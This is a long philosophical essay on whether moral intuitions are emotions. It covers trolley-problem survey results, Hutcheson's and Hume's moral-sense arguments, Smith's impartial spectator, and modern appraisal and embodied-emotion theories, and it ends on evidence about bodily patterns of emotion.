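# Moral Intuitions as Emotions: Sentimentalist Accounts and Their Evidence

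## Moral intuitions, emotions and the claim that links them

A moral intuition is a response, made without conscious inference, that something is right or wrong, and people treat it as a starting point for moral belief. Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state it is. Sentimentalists think feelings play the main role in morality. Some of them, in a tradition that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosophers Francis Hutcheson and David Hume, think moral intuitions are emotions or consist of them. Their opponents think moral intuitions come from unnoticed reasoning or from an intellectual grasp of moral truths, and that the feeling is a by-product.

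Much of the modern argument concerns two invented cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which will kill him. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet most people accept turning the trolley and far fewer accept pushing the man. Cases about whether one person may be harmed to save several others are called sacrificial dilemmas. The psychologist Joshua Greene separates two questions about them: why people approve of sacrificing one person in one case and not in the other, and when they ought to approve of it.

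Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, asked website visitors about versions of both cases. Of these visitors, 89% said it was permissible to turn the train and 11% said it was permissible to push the man. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments on large samples, found that the figures were 71% and 17% among 6,842 people. The gap stayed wide among those who already knew the trolley problem. Philosophers divide in a similar way. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from 2020, 63% of respondents favoured switching and 13% opposed it, while 22% favoured pushing and 56% opposed it.

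The preference for switching over pushing is more stable than the condemnation of pushing. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people and found more support for switching than for pushing in every country. But average support across countries was 81% for switching and 51% for pushing. The participants had chosen to visit a popular website, a third of them were probably young, college-educated men, and they were asked what the man in the story should do rather than what is permissible. Any of this may have raised the figure for pushing, but it is still too high to call the rejection of pushing a human universal.

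Hauser and colleagues also tested a pair of cases in which nobody pushes anybody. In both, a person throws a switch and one man dies, but in one case his death is the means of saving the five and in the other it is a foreseen side effect. Here 56% of participants accepted the first act and 72% the second, a gap of 16 points, compared with 78 in the original pair. People do seem to distinguish means from side effects, but most of the original gap must have other sources, and physical contact with the victim is one candidate. A sentimentalist will say that the thought of shoving a man to his death arouses a feeling that the thought of throwing a switch does not. Another explanation is that people rapidly and unconsciously work out who does what to whom, and that the feeling comes later. The percentages fit both explanations. So does the study's finding that most participants could not give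 a justification that accounted for their own pattern of answers, which counts against conscious reasoning from a principle but does not show that feelings produced the judgments.

### Two senses of "intuition"

Psychologists and philosophers use the word "intuition" differently. For psychologists, an intuition is usually any output of a fast, automatic and unconscious process. Hauser and colleagues, for instance, call a judgment intuitive if unconscious processes produced it. Philosophers tend to identify intuitions by their role in justifying beliefs. Antti Kauppinen's *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition* describes a stronger and a weaker version of this role. In the stronger version, having the intuition that pushing is wrong gives a person some justification for believing it without inferring it from anything else, though further considerations can defeat that justification. In the weaker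 version, she may treat the intuition as an initially credible starting point while she adjusts her principles and verdicts until they fit together.

Many things are intuitions only in the psychologist's sense. In Kauppinen's example, it is intuitive that rainy summers increase sales of holidays in the sun, but anyone who believes this has drawn a quick inference from experience and could be asked to state it. Conversely, someone may have to think hard about a complicated case before it strikes her as wrong, and this can still be an intuition in the philosopher's sense because she has not derived it as a conclusion. Surveys that count moral verdicts therefore don't show how many of them express intuitions in the philosopher's sense. Hauser and colleagues excluded participants who answered a scenario in under four seconds, not those who took their time, and a participant who answered "no"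 to the push could have been reporting an immediate impression, a remembered rule or the result of a minute's deliberation.

Philosophers have three main accounts of what they call intuitions. According to Nimtz (2010), David Lewis and Daniel Dennett identified intuitions with beliefs, so that to have the intuition that pushing is wrong is simply to believe it. Others, including Ernest Sosa, take an intuition to be an inclination to believe something, or an attraction to assent to it, that comes from understanding it. On the third account, an intuition is an appearance, or seeming, which is an experience that presents something as being so. A seeming can persist in someone who believes otherwise, just as two squares of the same grey can still look different to a person who knows that they match.

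The main argument that intuitions are appearances is that people have intuitions they do not believe. A convinced utilitarian, who thinks that one should always do the most good, may conclude that the man should be pushed, even though pushing him still seems wrong to her. She does not contradict herself as she would if she believed both that pushing is wrong and that it is not. The argument is strong against the view that intuitions are beliefs but weaker against the view that they are inclinations to believe, since one can be inclined to believe what one on balance rejects. Defenders of the appearance view therefore have to add that an intuition has a conscious character that a mere inclination lacks. Whether that character is emotional or purely intellectual is a further dispute.

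### Emotions and sentiments

An emotion is an episode, such as a burst of anger or a pang of guilt. Theories differ on whether it consists of an evaluation, a feeling of bodily change or something close to a perception, but most allow that it has a target and a formal object. The target is what the emotion is about, such as a bear or a piece of news. The formal object is the feature that the emotion presents its target as having, which is danger for fear and offence for anger. When someone is angry with the man who pushes, the man is the target, and her anger presents him as having done something offensive.

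An emotion can be right or wrong about the world because it has a formal object. Fear of a bear is fitting if the bear is dangerous and unfitting if it is stuffed. Emotions can also persist despite contrary beliefs, and philosophers call such emotions recalcitrant. A passenger may be afraid of a flight that she sincerely believes to be safe. Her fear still presents the flight as dangerous, much as the push still seems wrong to the utilitarian. Sentimentalists about intuition build on this resemblance, but it does not establish that intuitions and emotions are states of the same kind. Many emotions also have nothing to do with morality, such as the anger of a driver stuck behind a slow car, so a sentimentalist has to explain what turns anger into a response to wrongness.

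A sentiment, as the term is used here, is a lasting disposition to have certain emotions towards something. Someone who loves a friend is disposed to feel joy when the friend does well and sadness when she does badly, and this disposition persists even while the person is asleep. Disapproval of cruelty is a disposition to be angry at cruel people and to feel guilty about one's own cruelty. Some authors use the word more loosely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) applies it to emotions, desires and plans as well as to dispositions to have them. Because emotions and dispositions are different, a report that someone judged a case "without emotion" can mean two things. She may have felt nothing while reading a short description of a trolley case, though she would be horrified to see the man fall, or she may have no disposition to be horrified at all.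 People of the first sort are common, and we can learn little about the second sort from evidence about them.

### Four sentimentalist theses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal to sort sentimentalist views. J., a handyman in a French seaside town, spends a day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows, work worth more than six hundred euros. The neighbour's wife cooks lunch for her husband and offers J. nothing. J. asks for no payment. A few days later the neighbour says it would be fun to take a diving course together, at about 150 euros. J. sees a chance for the neighbour to give him something in return, and says he would love to but cannot afford it. The neighbour goes alone. Most readers feel negatively towards the neighbour and think he acted wrongly. There are at least four ways to connect that feeling with that thought.

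Explanatory sentimentalists hold that readers judge the neighbour to have acted wrongly because of what they feel. Nobody denies that feelings influence moral judgment, so the sentimentalist claim has to be stronger. Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, formulates it as the view that emotions are necessary, either for making individual moral judgments or for having the capacity to make them. Its opponents are rationalists, who think that reasoning alone can produce moral judgments, and those intuitionists who attribute them to the intellect.

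Judgment sentimentalism is a view about what a moral judgment is, rather than what causes it. Constitutive sentimentalists hold that thinking a neighbour acted wrongly is at least partly a matter of having an emotion towards him or being disposed to feel one. Neo-sentimentalists hold instead that it is judging that a certain feeling towards him, such as anger, is fitting, which a person can do without feeling anything.

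Metaphysical sentimentalists claim that the wrongness of the neighbour's conduct depends on the responses such conduct causes or merits, roughly as being funny depends on amusement. They disagree with realists who think the conduct would be wrong whatever anyone was disposed to feel, and with error theorists, who think nothing is morally wrong.

Finally, epistemic sentimentalists hold that the feeling gives readers a justification for their belief. On this view, a reader who is indignant at the neighbour has some reason to think that he acted wrongly, and she may rely on that reason without further argument.

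One can accept some of these theses and reject the others. Some philosophers accept explanatory sentimentalism but not epistemic sentimentalism. They agree that evolved feelings drive moral beliefs, and conclude from this that the beliefs lack justification. One could also hold that an act is wrong if it merits anger, but that people use reasoning to find out which acts merit it. Kauppinen thinks that moral beliefs are ordinary beliefs, which need not contain any feeling, but that emotions can justify them.

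The claim that moral intuitions are emotions is easy to confuse with judgment sentimentalism because both say what a mental state consists of, but the first is about intuitions and the second is about judgments. The utilitarian who has decided in favour of pushing judges that it is right but has the intuition that it is wrong. Even if her intuition is an emotion, her judgment may not be. The claim about intuitions does bear directly on epistemic sentimentalism, because if intuitions justify beliefs and moral intuitions are emotions, then some emotions justify beliefs.

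### Causing, constituting and accompanying

Suppose that Anna reads the footbridge case. She is indignant at the man who pushes, and the push seems wrong to her. Suppose also that a drug could remove her indignation without changing her understanding of the case. Whether the push would still seem wrong to her depends on how that impression is related to her indignation.

If the indignation causes the seeming, the drug's effect depends on when she takes it. If she takes it before she reads the case, the push won't strike her as wrong, unless something else produces the same impression. The push may still seem wrong to her if she takes the drug an hour after reading, because an effect can outlast its cause.

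If Anna's indignation constitutes the push's seeming wrong to her, the drug always removes both, just as removing a statue's clay destroys the statue. She may still believe that the push is wrong, because she remembers how it struck her or accepts a rule against killing, but it will no longer seem wrong to her. Kauppinen compares a person who registers a death as a loss without feeling grief to a colour-blind person who believes that something is red. Anna would be in the same position about the push.

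If the indignation merely accompanies the seeming, the drug will not change how the push seems to Anna. An unconscious analysis of the case, which picks out that the man dies as a means, may both make the push seem wrong and arouse the indignation. Or the indignation may be a reaction to the push seeming wrong. Either way, the push will seem as plainly wrong to Anna as before, though she may care less about its wrongness.

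These possibilities are hard to tell apart in practice. Brain regions associated with emotion are active when people make moral judgments, but Kauppinen points out that this leaves open whether the emotions cause the judgments, result from them or constitute them. Evidence of unconscious analysis does not show that emotions merely accompany moral intuitions either. Hauser and colleagues allow that an appraisal of causes and intentions and an emotional process may both contribute to moral intuitions, at different times, and Hume thought that much reasoning often has to prepare the way for a sentiment. The analysis might identify the shove as a killing, and indignation might still make it seem wrong.

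The constitutive claim is also about intuitions, whereas experimenters usually record verdicts. On any of the three hypotheses, Anna could still answer "no" after taking the drug when asked whether the push is permissible, because she can rely on her memory and her principles. A fairer test would use a case too unfamiliar for either to supply the answer, and would ask her both how the act strikes her and what she concludes. Without such a check, a sentimentalist could explain away every verdict given without feeling as a belief with no intuition behind it, and no verdict could count against the claim.

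### Intuitions as evidence

In the 2020 PhilPeople survey, 49% of philosophers favoured intuition-based philosophy as a method and 29% rejected it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) notes that if philosophers treat intuitions as a primary source of evidence, the respectability of much of their work depends on whether intuitions are fit to be evidence. In the footbridge case, a standard example, a philosopher who argues that utilitarianism is false because it implies we should push a man off the bridge relies on the fact that pushing him seems wrong.

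How we should check an intuition as evidence depends on how it relates to emotion. If the seeming that the push is wrong is itself indignation, as the constitutive view holds, we need to ask whether indignation at the push is fitting, and whether the person who feels it is in a position to respond well or is tired, partial or squeamish. If indignation only causes the seeming, we need to know how often feelings of that sort lead to true moral beliefs. If indignation merely accompanies the seeming, showing that the feeling is unreliable does not discredit the intuition, and the critic must examine the process that produced it. On the constitutive view, survey participants who answered "impermissible" but felt nothing had no intuition that the push was wrong. Hauser and colleagues did not record what participants felt, so their figures of 11% and 89% cannot show how many had that intuition.

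## Hutcheson, Hume and the moral sense

The Earl of Shaftesbury introduced the idea of a moral sense at the start of the eighteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that people have feelings about feelings. For example, someone who reflects on her own pity or gratitude comes to like it, and Shaftesbury thought that moral approval arises from this kind of liking. Francis Hutcheson, an Irish Presbyterian who ran an academy in Dublin, developed the idea into a theory. In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), he defines a sense as a disposition of the mind to receive ideas from objects present to it, independently of the will. This definition covers both sight and the capacity to find regular shapes beautiful. He defines the moral sense as "a Determination of our Minds to receive amiable or disagreeable Ideas of Actions"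 before we form any opinion about what we might gain or lose by them.

Hutcheson did not think that the moral sense supplies innate knowledge. A person can be pleased by kindness without knowing any moral principle, just as a listener can enjoy a harmony without knowing any mathematics. Her pleasure always comes from the motive. Hutcheson says that even a hermit would admit that temperance has no moral worth if it serves neither God nor mankind, and that courage with no regard to protecting anyone would only qualify its owner for the madhouse.

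### Approval and self-interest

Writing after Hutcheson, Adam Smith sorted theories of moral approval in *Of Systems of Moral Philosophy* by whether they derive it from self-love, reason or sentiment. Hutcheson argued for sentiment by ruling out the alternatives. He began with self-love, which Thomas Hobbes and Bernard Mandeville had held to be the source of approval.

If people approved only of what benefited them, Hutcheson argued, they would feel the same about a generous friend as about a fertile field, and they would resent an assault no more than an equal injury from a falling roof tile. People also admire those who lived too long ago to benefit them. A defender of self-love may say that readers of history imagine how they would have fared at the time. But such readers should then favour the winners, and even love Sinon, who tricked the Trojans into taking in the wooden horse, because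 he would have been useful to them if they had been Greeks.

Another of Hutcheson's cases separates approval from self-interest. Persecuted craftsmen fled to Britain and taught its people trades that supported millions of the poor. Dutch magistrates fought off Spanish rule and founded a republic that became Britain's commercial rival. Britons gained more from the craftsmen but admire the magistrates more. He also argues that a bribe may induce a man to cheat an orphan but won't make him approve of doing so, any more than a doctor's advice makes a foul medicine taste good.

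Some defenders of self-love replied that generous acts benefit everyone in the end. Hutcheson answered that people admire generosity as soon as they hear of it, without working out its distant consequences. This answer is weak by itself, since people might work out the consequences without noticing. His example of buried treasure is stronger. A traveller who digs up an old Greek hoard gains far more from the miser who hid it than from Codrus, the king who died for Athens, yet he doesn't think the miser a hero. If his admiration came from calculating his own benefit, even quickly and unconsciously, he would admire the miser more. But a rationalist can accept all these cases, because someone who grasped by reason that public spirit is good would also admire Codrus and the Dutch.

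### Exciting and justifying reasons

In *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728), Hutcheson takes reason to be the power of finding out true propositions. Rationalists such as Samuel Clarke held that good actions conform to reason or to the fitness of things. Hutcheson objects that there are as many truths about robbery as about respect for property. For example, it is true both that respect for property encourages industry and that robbery discourages it. Rationalists therefore have to explain which truths make an action good.

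Hutcheson, borrowing from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, distinguishes two kinds of reasons for an action. An exciting reason is a truth that explains what moved the agent, and a justifying reason is a truth that explains why the action deserves approval. For example, a lover of luxury's exciting reason for pursuing wealth is that it buys pleasures. A justifying reason for risking one's life in a just war is that fighting in it protects honest fellow citizens.

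Hutcheson argues that exciting reasons, the reasons that move us to act, presuppose desires. The truth that wealth can buy pleasure moves only someone who wants pleasure, and no further truth makes her want it. Likewise, a person who cares nothing for others will not be moved by learning that a hundred people's happiness is greater than one person's. Someone with no desire for heaps of stones is similarly unmoved by learning that a hundred stones are more than one.

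Hutcheson argues that justifying reasons presuppose a moral sense. Showing that an action achieves its end does not justify it, since wicked actions can achieve their ends too, so a justification must concern the ultimate end. Suppose someone says that we should pursue the public good because God wills it. If we ask why we should approve of doing what God wills, she may say that God is our benefactor. If we then ask why we should approve of serving a benefactor, Hutcheson thinks she can offer no further truth as a reason, just as we can give no reason for liking a pleasant fruit.

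The argument shows that justifications come to an end, but not that they end in a feeling. Richard Price, a Welsh minister, agreed in *A Review of the Principal Questions and Difficulties in Morals* (1758) that we approve of some actions without further reason. But he thought we approve of them through the understanding, much as we accept self-evident truths without proof.

### Hume's argument against reason

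In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* published in 1740, Hume had already argued that the understanding has no such power. He divides the contents of the mind into impressions, which include sensations and passions, and ideas, which are fainter copies of impressions, and asks which we use to distinguish virtue from vice. If reason draws the distinction, it must use ideas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* identifies three arguments against reason drawing it: the influence argument, the representation argument and the divide-and-conquer argument.

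The influence argument is short:

1. Morality influences passions and actions. The thought that an act is unjust can stop someone from doing it.
2. Reason alone has no such influence.
3. So moral distinctions do not come from reason alone.

Hume supports the second premise by listing the two ways reason can influence conduct. Through reason, a person can learn that something she would want or fear exists, or find the means to something she already wants. In either case, a passion moves her to act. Mistakes about these things don't make anyone wicked. A man who mistakes a nasty fruit for a delicious one, and then chooses the wrong way to reach it, has made two errors, but neither is immoral.

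A rationalist will say that recognising a duty can move a person by itself. She may also question what Hume means by his first premise, that moral judgments influence people. If they do so only because people separately want to do what is right, then they motivate in the same way as the belief that a fruit is delicious, which moves only people who want such fruit, and reason could supply them. Hume needs moral judgments to move people without a separate desire to do right, and common experience does not establish that they do.

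Hume's representation argument starts from the claim that reason discovers truth and falsehood, which consist in agreement or disagreement with relations between ideas or with matters of fact. Hume says that passions, volitions and actions cannot agree or disagree with anything because they are "original facts and realities, compleat in themselves". They are therefore neither true nor false, and reason cannot endorse or contradict them. Since actions can be blameable but cannot be unreasonable, being blameable is not the same as being unreasonable.

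In the divide-and-conquer argument, Hume says that the understanding can only compare ideas or infer matters of fact, so any vice it discovers must be a relation or a matter of fact. To show that vice is not a relation, he describes an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that outgrows and kills the parent tree. He argues that the sapling stands in the same relations to the oak as a murderer does to the parent he kills, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume replies to the objection that the sapling has no will by saying that the murderer's will only causes his action and does not alter the relations. But Hume overlooks that the murderer knows his victim is his parent and intends the death, and a tree cannot stand in those relations to anything.

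Hume argues that vice is not a matter of fact that reason could infer. He asks the reader to examine a wilful murder, where she will find motives, passions, volitions and thoughts, but no vice until she looks into herself and notices a feeling of disapproval. On this account, someone who examined the footbridge case would find the shove, the intention and the death, but would find the wrongness only in her own response. A realist can reply that the wrongness depends on the intention and the death, so we should not expect to find it as a separate item.

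Having ruled out ideas, Hume concludes that we distinguish virtue from vice by impressions: "Morality, therefore, is more properly felt than judg'd of". Virtue pleases us and vice makes us uneasy. He calls these feelings sentiments, meaning episodes rather than lasting dispositions. Not every pleasure is moral. Wine and music please us in different ways, and the pleasure we take in a character is moral only if we consider the character without regard to our own interests. Hume adds that the feeling is often so gentle that we mistake it for an idea. This makes his theory hard to test, because people who report judging coolly may have had a feeling they didn't recognise.

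Hume gave reasoning a large part in preparing moral judgments. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he grants that there are plausible arguments for basing morality on reason and for basing it on sentiment, and that the many moral disputes in ordinary life seem to favour reason. He also says that for a sentiment to discern its object properly, "it is often necessary, we find, that much reasoning should precede" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This reasoning establishes what the agent did, what he intended and whom the act affected. To refute Hume, an experimenter would have to show that such conclusions can produce a moral verdict without any feeling.

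### Sympathy and the common point of view

Hutcheson attributed the moral sense to God's design. Hume used a more general principle, sympathy, to explain why people's characters please or displease us. By sympathy he meant the passing of feelings from one person to another, not pity.

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume says that we never perceive another person's passion directly. We perceive its effects in the person's voice and gestures and infer the passion that caused them. This gives us an idea of the passion, which becomes so lively that it turns into the passion itself. We can also infer a passion from its causes. Hume says that if he saw assistants lay out the bandages and heat the irons for an operation, he would feel pity and terror before the surgeon began.

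For Hume, sympathy explains how we can approve of qualities that do us no good. A generous man's character tends to please the people around him, and when we think of their pleasure we come to share it. Hume considers two objections to this account. The first is that we sympathise more with friends than with strangers, and more with compatriots than with foreigners, yet we think the same qualities equally virtuous in England and in China. If approval came from sympathy, it seems that it should also weaken with distance.

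Hume replies that we correct for our position. If we described people only as they appeared from where we each stood, we would contradict one another, and we would contradict ourselves as our circumstances changed. To be able to talk to each other, we adopt a common point of view, setting aside our own interests and considering how a person's character affects that person and those who deal with him. A master may feel more affection for his diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history. But he does not conclude that the servant is the better man, because he knows he would admire Brutus more if both men were equally close to him.

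The other objection concerns virtue that achieves nothing. A kind man in a dungeon helps nobody, so an observer has no actual pleasure to share. Yet, as Hume puts it, "Virtue in rags is still virtue". He explains that when we consider a character suited to doing good, we imagine the good it would normally do and overlook the obstacle. For the same reason, we can admire a well-planned house even when we know that nobody will ever live in it.

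Adam Smith described both sympathy and the corrected standpoint differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith's spectator imagines being in another person's situation and approves if what she then feels roughly matches what she takes the other to feel. When she judges whether an act deserves blame, she considers whether she can share the victims' resentment and sympathise with the agent's motives. Resentment is proper if every impartial spectator would go along with it. People also apply this standard to themselves, which is how Smith explains conscience. Because they want others to sympathise with them, they bring their passions to a level that an imagined, well-informed and impartial spectator could share.

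Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, illustrates the need for such correction with a man in a fine suit who refuses a beggar the price of a coffee. An observer who empathises with the beggar will resent the rich man, but if she takes up the rich man's point of view, she may resent the beggar for living off other people's work. She could escape this inner conflict by ignoring one of them, but that would worsen the conflict between people. Kauppinen concludes that we have to empathise less with those close to us and more with those distant from us, until anybody who did the same could share our response. He thinks that judgments based on feelings regulated in this way may well be sound. The procedure counteracts favouritism, but it may not be able to correct a bias that everyone has, because people who all feel disgust at a harmless practice will agree about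 it from any standpoint.

### Whether approval is the feeling

Readers of Hume disagree about whether he thinks approval is a feeling or is caused by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes approval on his account as "caused, if not constituted, by pleasure of a special kind". Hutcheson had been no clearer, writing that approval of one's own action "denotes, or is attended with a Pleasure".

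Some of Hume's writing favours the constitutive reading. He says that "the very feeling constitutes our praise or admiration" and denies that we infer that a character is virtuous from the fact that it pleases us. But in the passage about wilful murder, he says that someone who calls an action vicious means only that contemplating it gives her a feeling of blame, which makes her judgment sound like a belief about her feeling.

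Hume's treatment of distance counts against identifying approval with a present feeling. In his example, a master feels more for his servant than for Brutus but does not esteem the servant more. Hume also admits that our feelings do not always change when we try to correct them, and says that in those cases we at least correct our language. He says that when we blame an ancient crime as much as a recent one, we mean that we know it would arouse disapproval just as strong if it were as near.

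These passages are easier to reconcile if we distinguish intuitions from judgments, which Hume does not do. Our intuition that a character is good may be the pleasure we take in it, while our considered judgment is a belief about how it would affect us from the common point of view. On this reading, Hume supports the claim that moral intuitions are feelings without holding that every moral judgment is a feeling.

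### Passions that represent nothing

The representation argument makes it hard to use Hume's theory to explain how intuitions justify beliefs. A visual experience can justify the belief that a wall is red because it presents the wall as red. If a passion represents nothing, disapproval of a murder does not present the murder as wrong, and it is unclear how the disapproval could justify the belief that the murder was wrong.

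One reply is that the belief is about the feeling. If "the murder was wrong" means that I disapprove of it, my disapproval makes the belief true, and I can know by introspection that I disapprove. But then if one person says that the murder was wrong and another says that it was not, they do not contradict each other, because each describes only his own feelings. If the belief is instead about how people would feel from the common point of view, my feeling can be evidence for it, but only if I have reason to think that I have corrected for my interests and my distance from what happened. This conflicts with the epistemic sentimentalists' claim that the feeling justifies the belief without further argument.

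Another response is to hold that passions do represent things, as many modern theories of emotion do. Hume himself writes that in feeling a certain kind of pleasure at a character "we in effect feel that it is virtuous", which sounds as if the feeling represents the character as virtuous. Sentimentalists who take this view have to give up the representation argument, because a passion that represents its object can also misrepresent it. They can still use the influence argument and the divide-and-conquer argument.

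### Checking the moral sense

Gilbert Burnet, a clergyman who debated with Hutcheson in the *London Journal* in 1725, asked how we know that the moral sense does not deceive us. He thought the pleasure we take in an action does not show that the action is good. On his view, reason has to establish that, and the pleasure is a reaction to the judgment.

Hutcheson replies that other senses also mislead us and that reason corrects them too. Jaundice was thought to make things look yellow, and illness can make good food taste unpleasant. A sick person can correct these impressions by reasoning, but nobody infers that we perceive colours or flavours by reason. A compassionate person may at first think it cruel to execute a criminal. If she then learns by reasoning how much harm the execution prevents, she may approve of it, but her approval still comes from the moral sense.

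This is a good answer to the argument that whatever reason can correct must come from reason. But it does not explain how we could discover a fault in the moral sense itself, one that made a person respond wrongly to an action she understood perfectly well. Hutcheson doubts that this ever happens. If it did, he says, reason could only remind her of what she used to approve of and tell her what people generally approve of.

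He also imagines someone whose moral sense approves of malice. That person and an ordinary person would each think the other's sense perverted. An observer with no moral sense could see that the ordinary sense makes its owner happier, but not that it is morally better. Hutcheson holds that we cannot call the moral sense itself morally good or evil, just as we don't call the sense of taste sweet or bitter. He can therefore call the malicious sense disadvantageous, but he can call it mistaken only by judging it with the ordinary sense. That does little to answer Burnet, and modern critics raise a similar worry when they ask how reliable moral feelings are.

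John Balguy, another rationalist, applied the objection to God. If benevolence is better than its opposite, he argued, something makes it better, and this must be the foundation of morality. If nothing does, God acts on a blind impulse. Hutcheson answered that by this standard anyone who pursues an ultimate end acts blindly, including someone who seeks her own happiness. Even a God guided by the fitness of things would need a prior reason to care about fitness, and then a reason for that. The reply shows that the rationalists' chain of reasons also has to end somewhere, though they can say it ends in a truth.

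Price used the comparison with colour to argue against the moral sense. He argued that if colours are only sensations in observers, then strictly speaking no object is coloured, and if right and wrong are only sensations, no action is right or wrong. A sentimentalist can reply that a red object is one that looks red to normal observers in good light, and a wrong action is one that arouses disapproval in suitable observers. Wrongness would then be a response-dependent property that actions really have. But the sentimentalist must say which observers are suitable. If they are the majority, an action would become right if most people came to approve of it. If they are the people who respond correctly, we need some other way of telling which responses are correct.

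## Theories of emotion: appraisal, bodily feeling and perception

Modern theories of emotion give more definite accounts of what a feeling is than Hutcheson or Hume did, and each implies a different view of moral intuition. Suppose Leah is queuing in a shop. A blind man pays with a twenty-pound note, the shopkeeper gives him change for a ten, and Leah is angry. Within a second or two, she sees the notes change hands, her heart speeds up, the shopkeeper's conduct strikes her as outrageous, and she wants to say something. The theories disagree about which of these is the anger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have mainly treated emotions as experiences, evaluations or motivations, and every theory of these kinds seems to face counterexamples.

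On motivational theories, Leah's anger is her urge to confront the shopkeeper. An urge is a poor candidate for an intuition, because wanting to confront him is not the same as his conduct seeming wrong to her. Sentimentalists about intuition have therefore drawn mostly on theories that treat emotions as evaluations or experiences.

### Judgment theories and recalcitrant anger

Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum hold that emotions are evaluative judgments. On their view, Leah's anger is her judgment that the shopkeeper has wronged the blind man. *Critical review* (Ramirez, 2013), a discussion of the philosopher Jesse Prinz's work, quotes Solomon as allowing that these judgments are usually neither conscious nor deliberate. The speed of Leah's anger is therefore no objection to the theory. If the theory is right, her moral intuition is a belief she forms very quickly.

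Prinz objects that a person can judge that someone has wronged her without being angry, then or later. So the judgment is not enough for anger, and recalcitrant emotions suggest that it is not necessary either. Suppose the shopkeeper opens the till and shows Leah that the note was a ten. She believes him, but she is still angry with him as she walks home. If her anger is the judgment that he cheated the man, she now believes both that he did and that he didn't. People sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, but usually without noticing. Leah knows about the conflict and has no doubt about what happened.

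Perceptual theorists compare Leah to someone who knows that two lines are the same length but still sees one as longer, and who does not contradict herself. This comparison understates Leah's conflict, because she may think it unreasonable to stay angry, while nobody thinks it unreasonable to see the lines as unequal. Judgment theories overstate the conflict, which seems worse, because they attribute to Leah a belief that she plainly lacks. Perceptual theorists can explain the criticism of her anger in another way, by pointing out that people can train their tempers over time but cannot train themselves out of the illusion.

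Andrea Scarantino describes two less radical theories. Patricia Greenspan holds that an emotion is comfort or discomfort directed at a thought, and Joel Marks holds that it results from a belief together with a strong desire. Greenspan's theory can explain Leah's emotion on her walk home, because the thought that the shopkeeper cheated may still trouble her after she has rejected it, but Marks's theory cannot, because she no longer has that belief.

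### Appraisals

Many psychologists explain emotions by appraisals, which are evaluations of how something bears on a person's concerns. Richard Lazarus assigned each emotion a "core relational theme", a relation between a person and her surroundings that matters to her well-being. The theme of sadness is an irrevocable loss, and the theme of anger is a demeaning offence against oneself or one's own. Leah's anger does not fit its theme well, because she has never met the blind man. Either she counts any victim as one of her own, or anger on behalf of strangers needs a broader theme.

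Klaus Scherer divides appraisal into a sequence of checks. A person first registers whether an event is new, pleasant and relevant to her goals. She then assesses who caused it and what will follow, and then how well she can cope. Last, she compares the event with her own standards and those of her society. Leah would register that something has happened at the till, that the shopkeeper did it on purpose, that she could intervene, and that he has broken a rule of honest dealing. The checks can be fast and unconscious, and their results need not be beliefs. This helps explain recalcitrance, since an appraisal may persist after Leah has changed her mind.

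In Scherer's sequence of appraisal checks, the moral check comes last. It could cause anger, in which case its result may be the intuition and the anger only a consequence, or it could be a component of anger, which would make the intuition part of an emotion. Scherer's theory is compatible with both views and leaves open whether a person could complete the moral check without feeling anything.

### Bodily feelings and embodied appraisals

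William James argued in 1884 that bodily changes directly follow the perception of an exciting event, and that the emotion is our feeling of those changes. On his theory, Leah's anger is her feeling of her racing heart, hot face and tightening jaw. But then, as Ramirez explains, her anger represents only the state of her body. Since it is not about the shopkeeper, it cannot be an intuition that he acted wrongly.

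Prinz agrees with James that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, but gives a different account of what they represent. Pineda (2012) explains that Prinz distinguishes registering from representing. A mental state registers whatever reliably activates it, and it represents what it has the function of carrying information about. Offences reliably cause a certain pattern of changes in Leah's body, and she perceives that pattern. If evolution or learning gave her this perception because it detects offences, then it represents an offence, although it registers the bodily changes. Prinz compares it to a smoke alarm, whose beep represents smoke even though the alarm has no concept of smoke. He calls such perceptions embodied appraisals, and Leah's intuition would be one of them.

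Prinz supports the theory with experiments in which people report feeling happier when their faces are manipulated into a smile, although nothing good has happened. Ramirez objects that people need the concept of happiness to report being happy, so their reports cannot show that emotions occur without concepts. This objection is weak, because people also need the concept of a headache to report one, and nobody infers from this that headaches require concepts.

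The theory works only if the body reacts differently to offences than to dangers. If both produced the same reaction, Leah could not tell from perceiving it which one she faced.

### Do emotions have distinct bodily patterns?

Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, pooled 202 laboratory studies that aroused emotions in adults and measured changes in heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and sweating. No average change was specific to one emotion. Average heart rate rose above its resting level by 0.52 standard deviations in anger, 0.49 in fear and 0.33 in happiness. Systolic blood pressure rose by 0.66 in anger and 0.57 in fear. Breathing rate rose most in anger, by 1.47, compared with 0.91 in fear, but the anger figure came from only five samples, whose results varied widely.

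A combination of measurements might still identify an emotion when no single measurement does. To test this, Siegel and colleagues trained a computer program to predict from the bodily changes in each of 241 cases whether participants had experienced anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral condition. It was right in 76 cases (31.5%), but 75 of the cases were anger, so always answering "anger" would have done almost as well. Among the other 166 cases it was right in 30, about the rate expected from random guessing among the six options.

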